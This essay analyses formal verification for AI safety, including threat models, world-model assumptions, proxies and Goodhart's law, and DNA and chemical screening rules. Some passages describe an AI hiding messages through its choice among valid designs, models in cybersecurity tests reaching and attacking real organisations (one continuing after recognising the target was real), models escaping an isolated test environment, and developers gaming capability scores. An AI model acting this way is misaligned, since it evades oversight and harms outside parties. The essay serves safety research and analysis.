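The theorems rule out a checker that is right about *every* program, but a developer only needs to know about its own. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) makes this argument in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved that an entire operating system does what its specification requires. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

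Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection. They accept that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as train schedulers, but argue that a superintelligence meant to solve problems such as epidemics and poverty could not be so restricted. CSER answers that solving hard problems does not require running arbitrary programs, and that designers could build an AI that never does so. CSER has the stronger logical argument, because Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the AI can run any program. CSER also concedes that a system whose behaviour is predictable in principle may be far too complicated to predict in practice.

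A verifier can also avoid Cohen's paradox if it is allowed to leave a program undecided. Suppose it returns either "proved safe" or "not proved", and a computer runs only programs that are proved safe. Given P, the verifier returns "not proved", so P never runs. This result is not an error, because "not proved" doesn't mean that P is a virus. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly say that approximate methods must have some positive rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but if the verifier is sound, all its errors are false alarms.

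Another way around Turing's theorem, which assumes an endless tape, is to consider only machines with finite memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a program that runs long enough without new input must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. In principle a model checker could examine every state, as it did for the gate, but the number of possible states of one gigabyte of memory is about 2.4 billion digits long.

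Spinellis showed in 2003 that virus detection can remain hard even under tighter limits. Virus scanners usually look for known viruses on a known type of computer, so he considered whether a program is a mutated form of one particular virus of limited length. A scanner can answer this eventually, but the problem is *NP-complete*, which means that every known method takes exponentially long in the worst cases.

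His proof uses a virus that tests a logical formula as it spreads. The virus carries the formula, a counter and a record that starts as "false". Each generation tries one combination of truth values, changes the record to "true" if the formula comes out true, and adds one to the counter. The formula (x₀ ∨ x₁) ∧ ¬x₀ has four combinations to try. The third, in which x₀ is false and x₁ is true, makes the formula true, so the record reads "true" in every later generation. A version marked "true" can therefore have descended from the original virus only if some combination satisfies the formula, and a scanner has to decide whether one does. With 50 variables there are about a million billion combinations, and a scanner that is always right and always fast would have to find the answer without trying them all.

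Spinellis then points out that this matters little if false alarms are acceptable. A scanner could flag every program with the virus's general structure, whatever its record and counter contain. It would catch every descendant of the virus, along with some programs that could never have evolved from it, and its running time would grow only in proportion to the file's length. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, David Evans (2017) similarly concludes from the impossibility results that researchers have to redefine the problem and aim for solutions that work well in practice.

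A developer could treat copies of a model in the same way, by blocking every outgoing file large enough to contain a functional copy instead of deciding whether each file contains one. The check is trivial, but most of the files it blocks will be harmless. The check fails if someone divides the weights into small pieces or sends out a distilled model smaller than the limit, so the size limit needs its own domain assumptions.

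Designers can also restrict the computer on which a program runs. Cohen observed in 1987, with a one-line proof, that a system that can only display files cannot spread any virus, because nothing a user does on it can modify a file. But he added that virtually any system useful for science or software development has to let people run new information as a program. AI agents have the same problem. An agent that can only display text is easy to reason about, while an agent with an unrestricted command line, like those in the SOCK tests, can write and run any program. Removing the command line would make a proof much easier, but the agent could no longer do most of what people want it for.

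## Open-ended threats and the assumptions behind a proof

Most useful AI systems have to affect people and machines that their developers do not control. Some critics of formal verification conclude that it cannot protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. Their argument has four steps:

1. A proof covers only what its world model represents.
2. Catastrophic threats run through people, living organisms and other people's software.
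3. Nobody can list all the routes by which an AI system could cause a catastrophe through these.
4. Therefore, no proof can rule out such a catastrophe.

A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by which routes and with which resources. Andrew Dickson made the general case against formal verification in 2024. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

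### What the Mars lander's engineers proved

Dickson starts from the premise that mathematical proofs are about systems of symbols. His main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail due to its own bugs. They proved nothing about the physical landing, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer.

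By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software faults account for roughly a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

This is Jackson and Zave's distinction between a specification and a requirement. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept it, but they disagree with Dickson about how far domain assumptions can bridge the gap between the two. Dickson argues from experience that such assumptions can't bridge much of it. A proof that a drone will never crash would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, somebody would probably be selling one. Engineers use formal methods on parts of self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

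That is good evidence that such proofs are hard, but weaker evidence that they will remain infeasible. Ammann points out that formal verification has taken a lot of skilled labour and expects AI to do much of it. She reports that AI systems' success rate on one theorem-proving benchmark rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Dickson answers that finding proofs was never the main obstacle. Building the model and writing the specification are harder, and better theorem provers alone do not do that work.

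### Somebody else's server

Other people's software should be the easiest of these threats to model, because every program has an exact description. Engineers can already prove that a program never writes outside its own memory and, with more effort, that it meets its specification for any input an attacker sends.

Suppose that the engineer instead wants to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's database server. Each request that the program sends may be perfectly ordinary, and the server may fail only after a particular sequence of them. The formula is short:

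∀s ∈ Servers: always ¬damaged(s)

When engineers prove that a program is secure, they consider every possible input to a single program, whose code they have. To prove that a program is harmless, they would have to consider its effects on every program it might interact with. They would need the code of every server it might contact, including the bugs nobody has found.

The engineer could try a sound over-approximation, in which a server may respond to any request in any way. This covers every unknown bug, but it also covers a server that breaks as soon as anyone connects to it. As a result, only a program that never contacts a server satisfies the formula.

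People are harder to model than servers. Dickson considers a proof that a chatbot's answer will never misinform anybody. The reader might post the answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller doesn't know which people to model. Checking that the answer is true would not be enough either, because true content can mislead people out of context, as a genuine photograph can.

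### Whether the model has to be precise

Dickson argues that strong guarantees would require precise models, which would require measurements nobody can make. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replies that the model behind a safety proof must be sound but need not be precise. A sound model can leave many quantities undetermined. In one of her examples, the model implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the equipment is safe up to 60, nobody needs to know whether the temperature will be 20 or 45.

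A model can also leave people's choices undetermined. Suppose a pump has a 1% chance of failing each day. When it fails, an alarm sounds, and the chance of an accident is 1% if the operator responds and 10% if the operator ignores it. Nobody knows how often operators ignore alarms, so the model assigns no probability to that choice, and the verifier assumes the worse one. The chance of an accident is therefore at most 0.1% a day (1% of 10%), however often operators ignore alarms.

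This answers the demand for complete data, but some data is still needed, since someone had to find out that the equipment is safe up to 60 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point. They suggest that the most ambitious world models could rest on proofs from the laws of physics, but add that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to measure.

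Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, so the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on its error, so the example doesn't show that a rough model can be sound.

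Like Seshia and colleagues, she recommends monitoring the system while it runs. She also adds a cautious backup controller that takes over when events diverge from the model's predictions. One design lets an advanced controller run only while the backup could still make the system safe. Because the verifier repeats this check constantly, it needs to check only about two steps ahead.

Monitoring works if it detects a divergence between the proof's model and reality before harm occurs, and if the system has a safe fallback. A drone can land when its sensor readings stop matching the model. But a chatbot's developer may learn only months later that a reader misused an answer, and a backup controller cannot retract the answer by then.

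### Routes that nobody has listed

A proof may be able to rule out a catastrophe even if nobody can list all the routes to it, because the proof doesn't have to deal with the routes one at a time. It is enough for the engineer to control a point that every route passes through. For example, a program that cannot send anything out of its own machine will not trigger a bug in any other server, including bugs that nobody has discovered.

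Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, and their highest level has no model of the surroundings, so the specification must hold in every possible world. "The program sends no data" could be such a specification, but "the program harms nobody" could not, because almost any action harms somebody in some possible world.

Ammann describes a less drastic way to control such a point. Suppose a contained AI system designs a component and a verifier confirms that the design meets its specification. If a million different designs would pass, the AI could use its choice among them to send a hidden message of about 20 bits. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the design is the only correct one. The AI can then only provide that design or decline to answer. This limits any hidden message to at most one bit, without anyone having to guess what it might contain.

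This removes the danger that comes from the AI's choice among designs, but the task itself can still be dangerous, since the unique correct answer to a request for a weapon is a weapon.

Such a restriction is useful only if the system can still do its job. A power grid controller can do a lot of good by choosing among settings engineers already understand. Ammann thinks her approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis and without chaotic dynamics, including power grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless there are enough people for their average behaviour to be predictable. She concedes it is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety "seems intractable".

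This concedes a lot, because the biological thresholds are about what a person does after reading a model's answers. The four-step argument is therefore strong against proofs about open conversation but much weaker against proofs about systems with narrow, well-understood outputs. Dickson thinks most or all of the AI threats of greatest concern are beyond strong proofs. Whether he is right depends partly on how much usefulness developers will give up to keep outputs narrow.

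A verified grid controller also doesn't stop anybody from using an unverified chatbot. Ammann answers that verified software could leave attackers with fewer weaknesses to exploit, whichever AI they use. This would reduce the danger from cyberattacks by making the targets more secure, without guaranteeing anything about the chatbot.

### Whether the problem has only moved

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that the guaranteed safe AI proposal leaves the problem of safety unsolved and has only "moved it around a bit", because somebody must now show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time directly on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why they expect it would or wouldn't.

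Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and says he likes formal verification, but thinks its supporters often claim too much for it. He distinguishes four layers: the properties people want, the specification, the program that implements it, and reality. A mistake can enter between each layer and the next. If the program is a neural network with a few billion parameters, it is far too large for current verification tools. Researchers could simplify the task by treating the parameters as exact real numbers, but Hatfield-Dodds considers the conclusions irrelevant to the model that actually runs, because computers round those numbers.

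Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but doing so does not necessarily make them easier to check.

Moving a problem into a proof's assumptions helps if it is easier to solve there. For the gate, the original question was whether any sequence of button presses could make the motors break it. After the proof, the remaining question is whether a relay can weld shut, which an engineer can test. For a chatbot that answers questions about biology, the original question was whether any reader could use the answers to make a weapon. After a proof, the remaining question is whether the world model includes everything a reader might do with the answers. That question is no easier, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection succeeds in this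 case.

### How small modelling errors accumulate

Dickson also complains that supporters of formal verification promise a failure rate of zero, whereas honest engineers offer estimates. Ammann calls this a false dichotomy, because a verifier can prove an upper limit on the chance of failure.

Such limits still depend on the world model. The table gives the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)ⁿ, for several error rates per step (ε) and numbers of steps (n).

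| Chance of a model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

These guarantees give only a minimum chance of staying safe. The true chance may be much higher, because a model can be wrong about the colour of a passing car without causing an accident.

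Even so, the required accuracy is high. A grid controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. At an error rate of one in 100,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of a day without errors is only about 42%.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI system for a limited period, then shutting it down unless a verifier approves it for another. With an error rate of one in 1,000 steps, the guarantee for a ten-step period is 99%, but over 100 such periods it falls to 37% unless somebody corrects the model between them. Monitoring can help more. A monitor that caught 99 of every 100 model errors before they did damage would reduce harmful errors to one in 100,000 steps and raise the guarantee for 1,000 steps from 37% to 99%.

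The multiplication also assumes that ε bounds the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been none so far*. If ε bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, because in the worst case no two errors occur on the same trace. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this guarantee is zero.

Attackers pose a more serious difficulty because they don't choose steps at random. If a model is wrong about one situation in a million, a careless user will probably never meet that situation, but an attacker may look for it and return to it every time. An AI system that plans with the model can also find its errors without any hostile intent, because a plan may look best where the model is too optimistic. An error rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to either case.

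### A test network that was connected to the internet

Domain assumptions can fail even when they are simple. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its models had to break into fictional companies and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about it. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

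Nobody had to prove a theorem to reason that the tests were safe, but the reasoning fits Jackson and Zave's scheme:

- the requirement was that the tests harm no real organisation;
- the specification let a model attack whatever it could reach;
- the domain assumption was that a model could reach only the fictional companies' machines.

The requirement does follow from the other two. A verifier would have confirmed this, and the proof would have been correct and useless.

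The case also shows why a small error rate per step can describe a modelling error poorly. The assumption was false throughout the misconfigured tests, including any run in which the model never looked beyond the fictional network. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, therefore makes the error look rarer than it was. More runs of the same tests would have given the models more chances to find the same open connection.

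A false assumption can also go unnoticed for months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search missed it. Anthropic later confirmed that all four incidents occurred in tests from the same partner.

Writing down an assumption helps only if somebody checks it. The assumption that a machine has no internet connection is easy to test, unlike most claims about people or biology. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

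The models were unreliable monitors. One continued its attack after recognising that it had probably reached a real system. Another suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

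Anthropic contrasts these incidents with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, in which the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment. The models themselves made the assumption of isolation false. Checking the network settings beforehand would not have revealed this, because they may have been exactly as intended.

### Young's impossibility theorem

The difficulty so far has been predicting what an AI system will cause. Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that there is also a mathematical limit on specifying which effects count as harmful.

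In Young's notation, O is the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I is the information in the specification. The *entropy* H(O) measures uncertainty about O in bits. If half of all situations are harmful, it is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. The *mutual information* I(O;I) is the amount of that uncertainty that the specification removes. A specification that always classifies situations correctly would remove the whole bit, and one that has nothing to do with harm would remove none. Young's theorem is that some uncertainty must always remain:

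I(O;I) < H(O)

The proof assumes that people define harm outside the system. Young reasons that O must therefore contain information missing from I. A perfect specification would determine O completely, which contradicts this, so no specification is perfect.

"O contains information that is missing from I" restates the inequality, so the proof assumes its conclusion. O being outside the system is not enough to establish the inequality. If somebody tosses a coin and writes the result on paper, the toss happened outside the paper, but the paper still contains the whole bit. A later summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), adds the condition that H(O) is greater than zero and appeals to the *data processing inequality*, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source. The coin toss is still a counterexample,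 since its entropy is one bit and copying the result adds no information.

Young's point about the meaning of "harm" is more persuasive. People disagree about whether chemotherapy is harmful when it prolongs a patient's life but makes it much worse. Young measures such disagreement as *semantic entropy*. If half of people use "harm" for physical injury, a quarter for emotional distress and a quarter for economic loss, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. No single definition can match what all of them mean. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a complete specification of harm, but it is an observation about people rather than a consequence of information theory. Young accepts that others could challenge the proof's assumptions.

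Even if the theorem were sound, it would apply only to *complete* specifications. A conservative specification forbids some harmless actions to be sure of forbidding the harmful ones, so it doesn't try to match the true classification. Suppose an AI system can take 100 equally likely actions, ten of which are harmful. The table compares two rules by the ratio I(O;I)/H(O), which Young proposes as a measure of how well a system is aligned.

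| Rule | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions forbidden | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid 30 actions, including all ten harmful ones | 0 | 20 | 41% |
| Forbid nine of the harmful actions and nothing else | 1 | 0 | 83% |

The first rule captures less than half of the information about harm, yet it prevents all the harm. The second rule scores twice as high but allows one harmful action. If that action is catastrophic, the first rule is much safer despite its lower score. Young's ratio does not distinguish between the error of allowing a harmful action and the error of forbidding a harmless one, but a safety specification only needs to avoid allowing harmful actions.

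A conservative rule can also handle disagreement about the meaning of harm by forbidding whatever counts as harm under any definition in use. This is practical for a robot arm, which can do useful work without hitting anybody. For a chatbot, it would forbid almost everything, because nearly any sentence could distress someone. The rule also still depends on the domain assumption that all ten harmful actions are among the 30.

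Young's own recommendations fit partial specifications well. In the first paper, Young advises researchers to develop systems that operate safely under incomplete specifications, and suggests that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm. In the later one, Young proposes hardware limits on a robot's speed, force and reach, which would work whatever the software did.

### Two kinds of proxy and Goodhart's law

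A developer who cannot specify a hazard has to check something else in its place. A *sufficient-condition proxy* is a narrower, checkable property that rules out the hazard if stated domain assumptions hold:

domain assumptions, proxy ⊢ ¬hazard

The rule "no data leaves the test network" can serve as a proxy for "the test does not attack outsiders over the internet", because meeting the first condition is enough to ensure the second. The rule is deliberately stricter than necessary, since a machine that downloads a routine software update breaks it but harms nobody. Dalrymple and colleagues call such properties "conservative", meaning that they aim to be sufficient for safety but not necessary.

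A model's score on a set of hacking exercises is only an indicator proxy, since even a low score doesn't rule out an attack.

*Goodhart's law* (Goodhart, 1975) is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is a serious problem for indicator proxies. Suppose existing models that solve fewer than 20% of the exercises are almost never able to break into a real company. A developer who needs a score below 20% could train the model to refuse such exercises. This would lower the score, but anyone who words the request differently may still be able to use the ability. The original correlation came from models whose developers had no reason to lower the score.

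The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat. If a developer tries 50 training methods and keeps the one with the lowest score, that method may have lowered the score without reducing the ability. The more methods the developer tries, the more chances there are to find one that lowers only the score.

Goodhart's law cannot break the link between a sufficient-condition proxy and safety, because the link is a logical implication, not a correlation. If the domain assumptions are true and the proxy holds, the hazard cannot occur, however hard anybody optimises. But optimisation can still find cases where the assumptions fail. For example, a system that gains something by reaching the internet may find a connection that the network's designers overlooked, as OpenAI's models did.

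Users will also press the people who write the rule for exceptions, because a sufficient-condition proxy forbids harmless and useful things. If the developer lets test machines fetch software updates from one approved address, the proof needs a new domain assumption that nobody can use that address to reach anything else. Each further exception makes the system more useful but adds another assumption that somebody has to check.

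Dalrymple and colleagues recommend reducing the pressure by choosing specifications that a system can satisfy completely. "Make the hacking score as low as possible" always leaves a reason to push further, whereas a system that meets "no data leaves the network" gains nothing by exceeding it. A fixed limit also helps with an indicator proxy, because a developer whose model meets the limit at 19% has no reason to push the score down to 5%. But the model may have reached 19% without becoming less able to attack anyone.

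## Rules that class sequences and chemicals as dangerous

Governments have written exact rules about dangerous materials for decades, and a developer could borrow them to avoid defining uplift. Instead of asking whether an AI system helps somebody build a weapon, the developer asks whether a particular output, such as a DNA sequence or the structure of a molecule, is on the forbidden side of a rule:

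always ∀x: produces(x) → ¬forbidden(x)

Anyone can check this formula on a single trace, without a control group of novices. It works for a language model, a protein-design program or a machine that makes DNA.

These rules miss much of what a language model could contribute to a weapon, such as a plan or an explanation of why an experiment failed, because it contains no sequence or molecule. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting on which the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%.

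The rule is therefore most useful when a design is turned into a physical material. In biology, this usually happens at DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. A check there works whichever program produced the design, which matters because many design tools are beyond anyone's control. In one analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

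### Lists, similarity and function

Suppose a locksmith must refuse to make any key that opens a certain vault, and the known key has ten cuts. The locksmith could refuse only exact copies of that key, any key that shares at least nine of its cuts, or any key that opens the vault.

| Object | Exact copy? | Shares nine cuts? | Opens the vault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect duplicate | yes | yes | yes |
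| A copy with one cut slightly too shallow | no | yes | yes |
| A copy with one cut missing | no | yes | no |
| A lock pick | no | no | yes |

The first column is a *list rule*, which is trivial to check but misses the imperfect copy. The second is a *similarity rule*, which catches both copies, including the useless one, but misses the lock pick. The third is a *function rule*, which is always right but requires the locksmith to try each object in the lock.

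Proteins, many of them harmless, can share a function without having similar sequences, so a similarity rule can miss some of them. Chan and colleagues report that an AI model designed working versions of lysozyme, an enzyme, that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural ones. A similarity rule with a 90% cut-off would miss these lysozymes. Lowering the cut-off to 30% would catch them, along with many unrelated proteins. Nobody can safely apply the function rule by experiment, because testing whether a sequence makes a dangerous organism requires making the organism.

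### The chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three *schedules* of chemicals that its members must declare and open to inspection. Each entry names either a single substance or a family, defined by a fixed core of atoms and a range of groups that may be attached to it. A harmless family defined in the same way would be "any alcohol with a chain of one to ten carbon atoms".

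Software can check such a definition exactly. It represents a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, then searches for the core and checks what is attached to it. Stefano Costanzi and colleagues have built a prototype that does this for the real schedules. The search always finishes because a molecule has finitely many atoms. Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the rule concerns the molecule's structure, not its effects in the body.

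For the same reason, an exact rule can leave out something deadly. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent that belonged to none of the scheduled families. A program that checked its structure would have correctly classed it as not scheduled. In November 2019, the Convention's members voted to add more chemicals and families to the schedules, the first change since the treaty was written. The additions took effect in June 2020.

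The nerve agent was already illegal as a weapon before then. The Convention's general definition covers any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This definition includes new substances, but it depends on intentions, which no program can determine from a molecule. The treaty therefore uses this broad definition to set what is forbidden and narrower, checkable lists to decide what inspectors look at.

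AI makes gaps in lists matter more. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who repurposed a drug-discovery model and generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, including some new ones. These were predictions, and many of the molecules might be harmless or impossible to make. Still, a list that changed once in over 20 years cannot keep up with a program this fast.

### What a sequence reveals

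The United States restricts who may hold certain pathogens and toxins, which it calls *Select Agents*. In 2006 a government advisory board asked whether predictions from genetic sequences could replace the list of named agents. *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that it was feasible to decide whether a new sequence belongs to a known group, but not to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

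The committee ranked prediction problems by difficulty. The easiest is predicting the function of one protein, followed by a set of proteins that act together, then a whole organism in a controlled environment, and finally two or more organisms interacting in nature. Predicting whether a microbe causes disease or spreads belongs to the hardest level because the answer also depends on the host and the surroundings. The committee concluded that experience with an agent would remain the only reliable predictor of its hazard for the foreseeable future. It thought predicting disease from sequence might be more than a century away.

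Officials consider more than biology when they decide which organisms are Select Agents, so even complete knowledge of an organism's biology would not determine its status. According to the National Research Council, they also consider economic impact, public perception and whether countermeasures exist, none of which can be read from a genome. A new vaccine could justify removing a pathogen from the list even if the pathogen had not changed.

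The committee's alternative was a "brighter line" around the names already on the list. For each agent a, experts would list the genetic parts it needs and say how far each part may differ from the known version:

agent(g, a) ⇔ ∀p ∈ parts(a): some stretch of g is within distance d(p) of p

A genome g counts as agent a if it contains a close enough match for every part on a's list. The parts would be "necessary, although not sufficient" for a working organism. If the experts have chosen the parts correctly and set the distances wide enough, the definition is a sound over-approximation that covers every working version of the agent and also some broken, harmless genomes, which is the safer way to err. However, it covers only agents already listed. For other worrying sequences, the committee sketched a "yellow flag" database that would prompt extra care without making anything illegal. It recommended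 neither system, partly because it had not weighed the costs.

The committee also argued that people who could not predict what a genome would do could not design a new one either. Progress since 2010 has weakened this argument. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies, of which the Council was part, found that AI tools could design fairly simple biological molecules but not yet a new virus. Chan and colleagues describe a later experiment in which AI-generated genomes produced 16 working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They add that AI-designed phages have stayed close to known sequences, and that no published study has used AI to design and make a new human pathogen.

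Design has advanced faster than the kind of prediction a safety rule needs. Success at design shows that a model's guesses are often good, and someone who can make and test 300 designs may be satisfied if one works. But a sound function rule must never classify a dangerous sequence as harmless, so it fails if it lets through even one in 300.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, recommends assessing AI models by their capabilities, such as helping to make a pathogen more transmissible, rather than by lists of pathogens. It argues that a list cannot anticipate new technology and may give a false sense of security, but accepts that lists provide clear rules that are easy to follow and remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms. This is sensible advice for evaluators, but it brings back the earlier problem for a verifier,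 who would need a budget, a baseline and a measure of help to specify "can help to make a pathogen more transmissible", and would need none of these to check for a match with a list.

### How well screening works

Companies that sell synthetic DNA commonly use software to compare each order with known hazards. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested four such tools. They used openly available AI software to create more than 70,000 digital variants of 72 proteins of concern. The tools did not reliably detect the variants. After the researchers and toolmakers developed fixes, the upgraded tools detected on average about 97% of the variants judged most likely to keep their original function.

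The repair was a large improvement, but the 97% is an average over one set of variants, so it does not bound what the tools would miss in another. The figure also depends on a program's estimate of which proteins would still work, because the researchers did not make them. The test therefore measured how often a screening tool agreed with a function predictor, which is useful evidence but weaker evidence of how often the tool is right about a real hazard.

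Asimov Press points out that more sensitive screening can flag too many orders for companies to review each one in detail, and that many regulated toxins have beneficial uses. A person therefore often needs to assess the customer behind a flagged order.

Official rules have started to move from judging sequences by their similarity to regulated agents towards judging them by function. A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. It first covered sequences that best matched a regulated agent, and from October 2026 it was also due to cover sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they came from. The expanded rule would still rely on a list, but one of functions that scientists have observed, which fits the 2010 committee's view that experience is the best guide. In May 2025 a presidential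 order called for officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

### Machines that refuse

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes DNA synthesis machines that "would not operate without a proof of safety". The paper's example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus. Each machine would contain secure hardware that checks a formal rule before the machine acts. If somebody tampered with the hardware, it would erase the cryptographic keys it needs to work.

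The proposal leaves open what the proof would be about. The same passage has design programs refusing any design that is not "provably safe for humans", which would require a function rule of the kind the 2010 committee thought out of reach. Omohundro later gave a more modest reading in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The machine would not work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the machine would make nothing else:

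always ∀s: makes(s) → approved(s)

Both predicates are easy to check because the board's approval can be a digital signature. The biology now rests on the domain assumption that whatever the board approves is safe. This rule also handles unknown hazards better than a list of forbidden sequences, because it blocks anything the board has not considered.

It also blocks nearly everything else. DNA has four letters, so there are about 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of just 300 letters, and much of the point of custom synthesis is to make new ones. Every new design would have to wait for the board's approval. That might be tolerable for a machine that makes a few standard products, but a research laboratory would find it very restrictive.

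SecureDNA, the screening system in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), uses a list of forbidden material instead. It cuts an order into short stretches, applies a transformation that nobody can feasibly reverse to both the stretches and the entries in a hazard database, and looks for matches between the results. This keeps both the customer's design and the list of hazards private. Hiding the list addresses one of the 2010 committee's worries, that publishing the parts of dangerous agents could help somebody build one. Authorised laboratories can present a certificate to obtain restricted DNA.

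Privacy matters most for *benchtop* synthesisers, small machines that let a laboratory make DNA on its own premises. Some customers buy them to protect trade secrets, so they may not want to send their designs to an outside screener. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* suggests that cryptographic methods could let these machines use secure, centralised screening. A proof about such a system can show that designs stay secret and are matched correctly against the database, but not that the database includes every dangerous sequence.

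Dalrymple and colleagues set a more ambitious target in Example 4.7 of their proposal. Its specification has two halves. The system must reject sequences that "could be used" to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and it must accept sequences with potential to benefit human health:

∀s: misusable(s) → rejected(s)

∀s: beneficial(s) → accepted(s)

No system can reject every misusable sequence and accept every beneficial one. Doctors use some regulated toxins as medicines, so the system would have to both accept and reject the sequences for those toxins. Either one requirement has to be weakened, or the formula has to include a condition on who is ordering.

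The example also describes an AI "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound. If this bound is the only test, the contradiction disappears, but the risk then depends on the customer as well as the sequence. A toxin gene that poses a small risk in a hospital laboratory poses a larger one in a terrorist's garage. The world model is described in a single line, "The relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which covers every step of the 2010 committee's ladder.

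### Simulating a body or checking a cell's surface

Dickson, who also argues against formal verification in general, thinks Example 4.7 is hopeless. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body together, over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell of about two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

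Ammann's reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is again that a sound model need not be precise. To predict how often a patient will cough, one might need the whole body. To guarantee that a virus will not infect anyone, she says, it is enough to take every protein the virus encodes, pair it with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus is harmless to people. The claim behind the check is:

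infects(v) → ∃p ∈ proteins(v) ∃q ∈ surface: lets_in(p, q)

A rule that refuses every virus with a suspicious pair removes the need to simulate a body, because it does not have to predict symptoms. It needs a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane. Whether the rule is a sound over-approximation depends on two further claims.

One assumption behind the rule is that every harm of concern requires entry into human cells, which is false for biological threats in general. Many bacteria cause disease without entering human cells, and some toxins act from outside. Pannu and colleagues also want to prevent pandemic-like events in animals and plants, where human cell surfaces are irrelevant. Even among viruses, some attach to sugars on the cell surface, which a check limited to proteins could miss. The rule could be widened to cover such cases, but each addition would depend on different biology,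 and nobody has shown that the list of additions would ever be complete.

The other claim is that a program can decide *lets_in* without missing a true case. AI models are now very good at predicting protein shapes and designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. Their accuracy has been measured, but they have no proved limit on their errors. A proof of the claim needs such a limit. A verifier could treat every uncertain pair as dangerous, which is sound but produces many false alarms.

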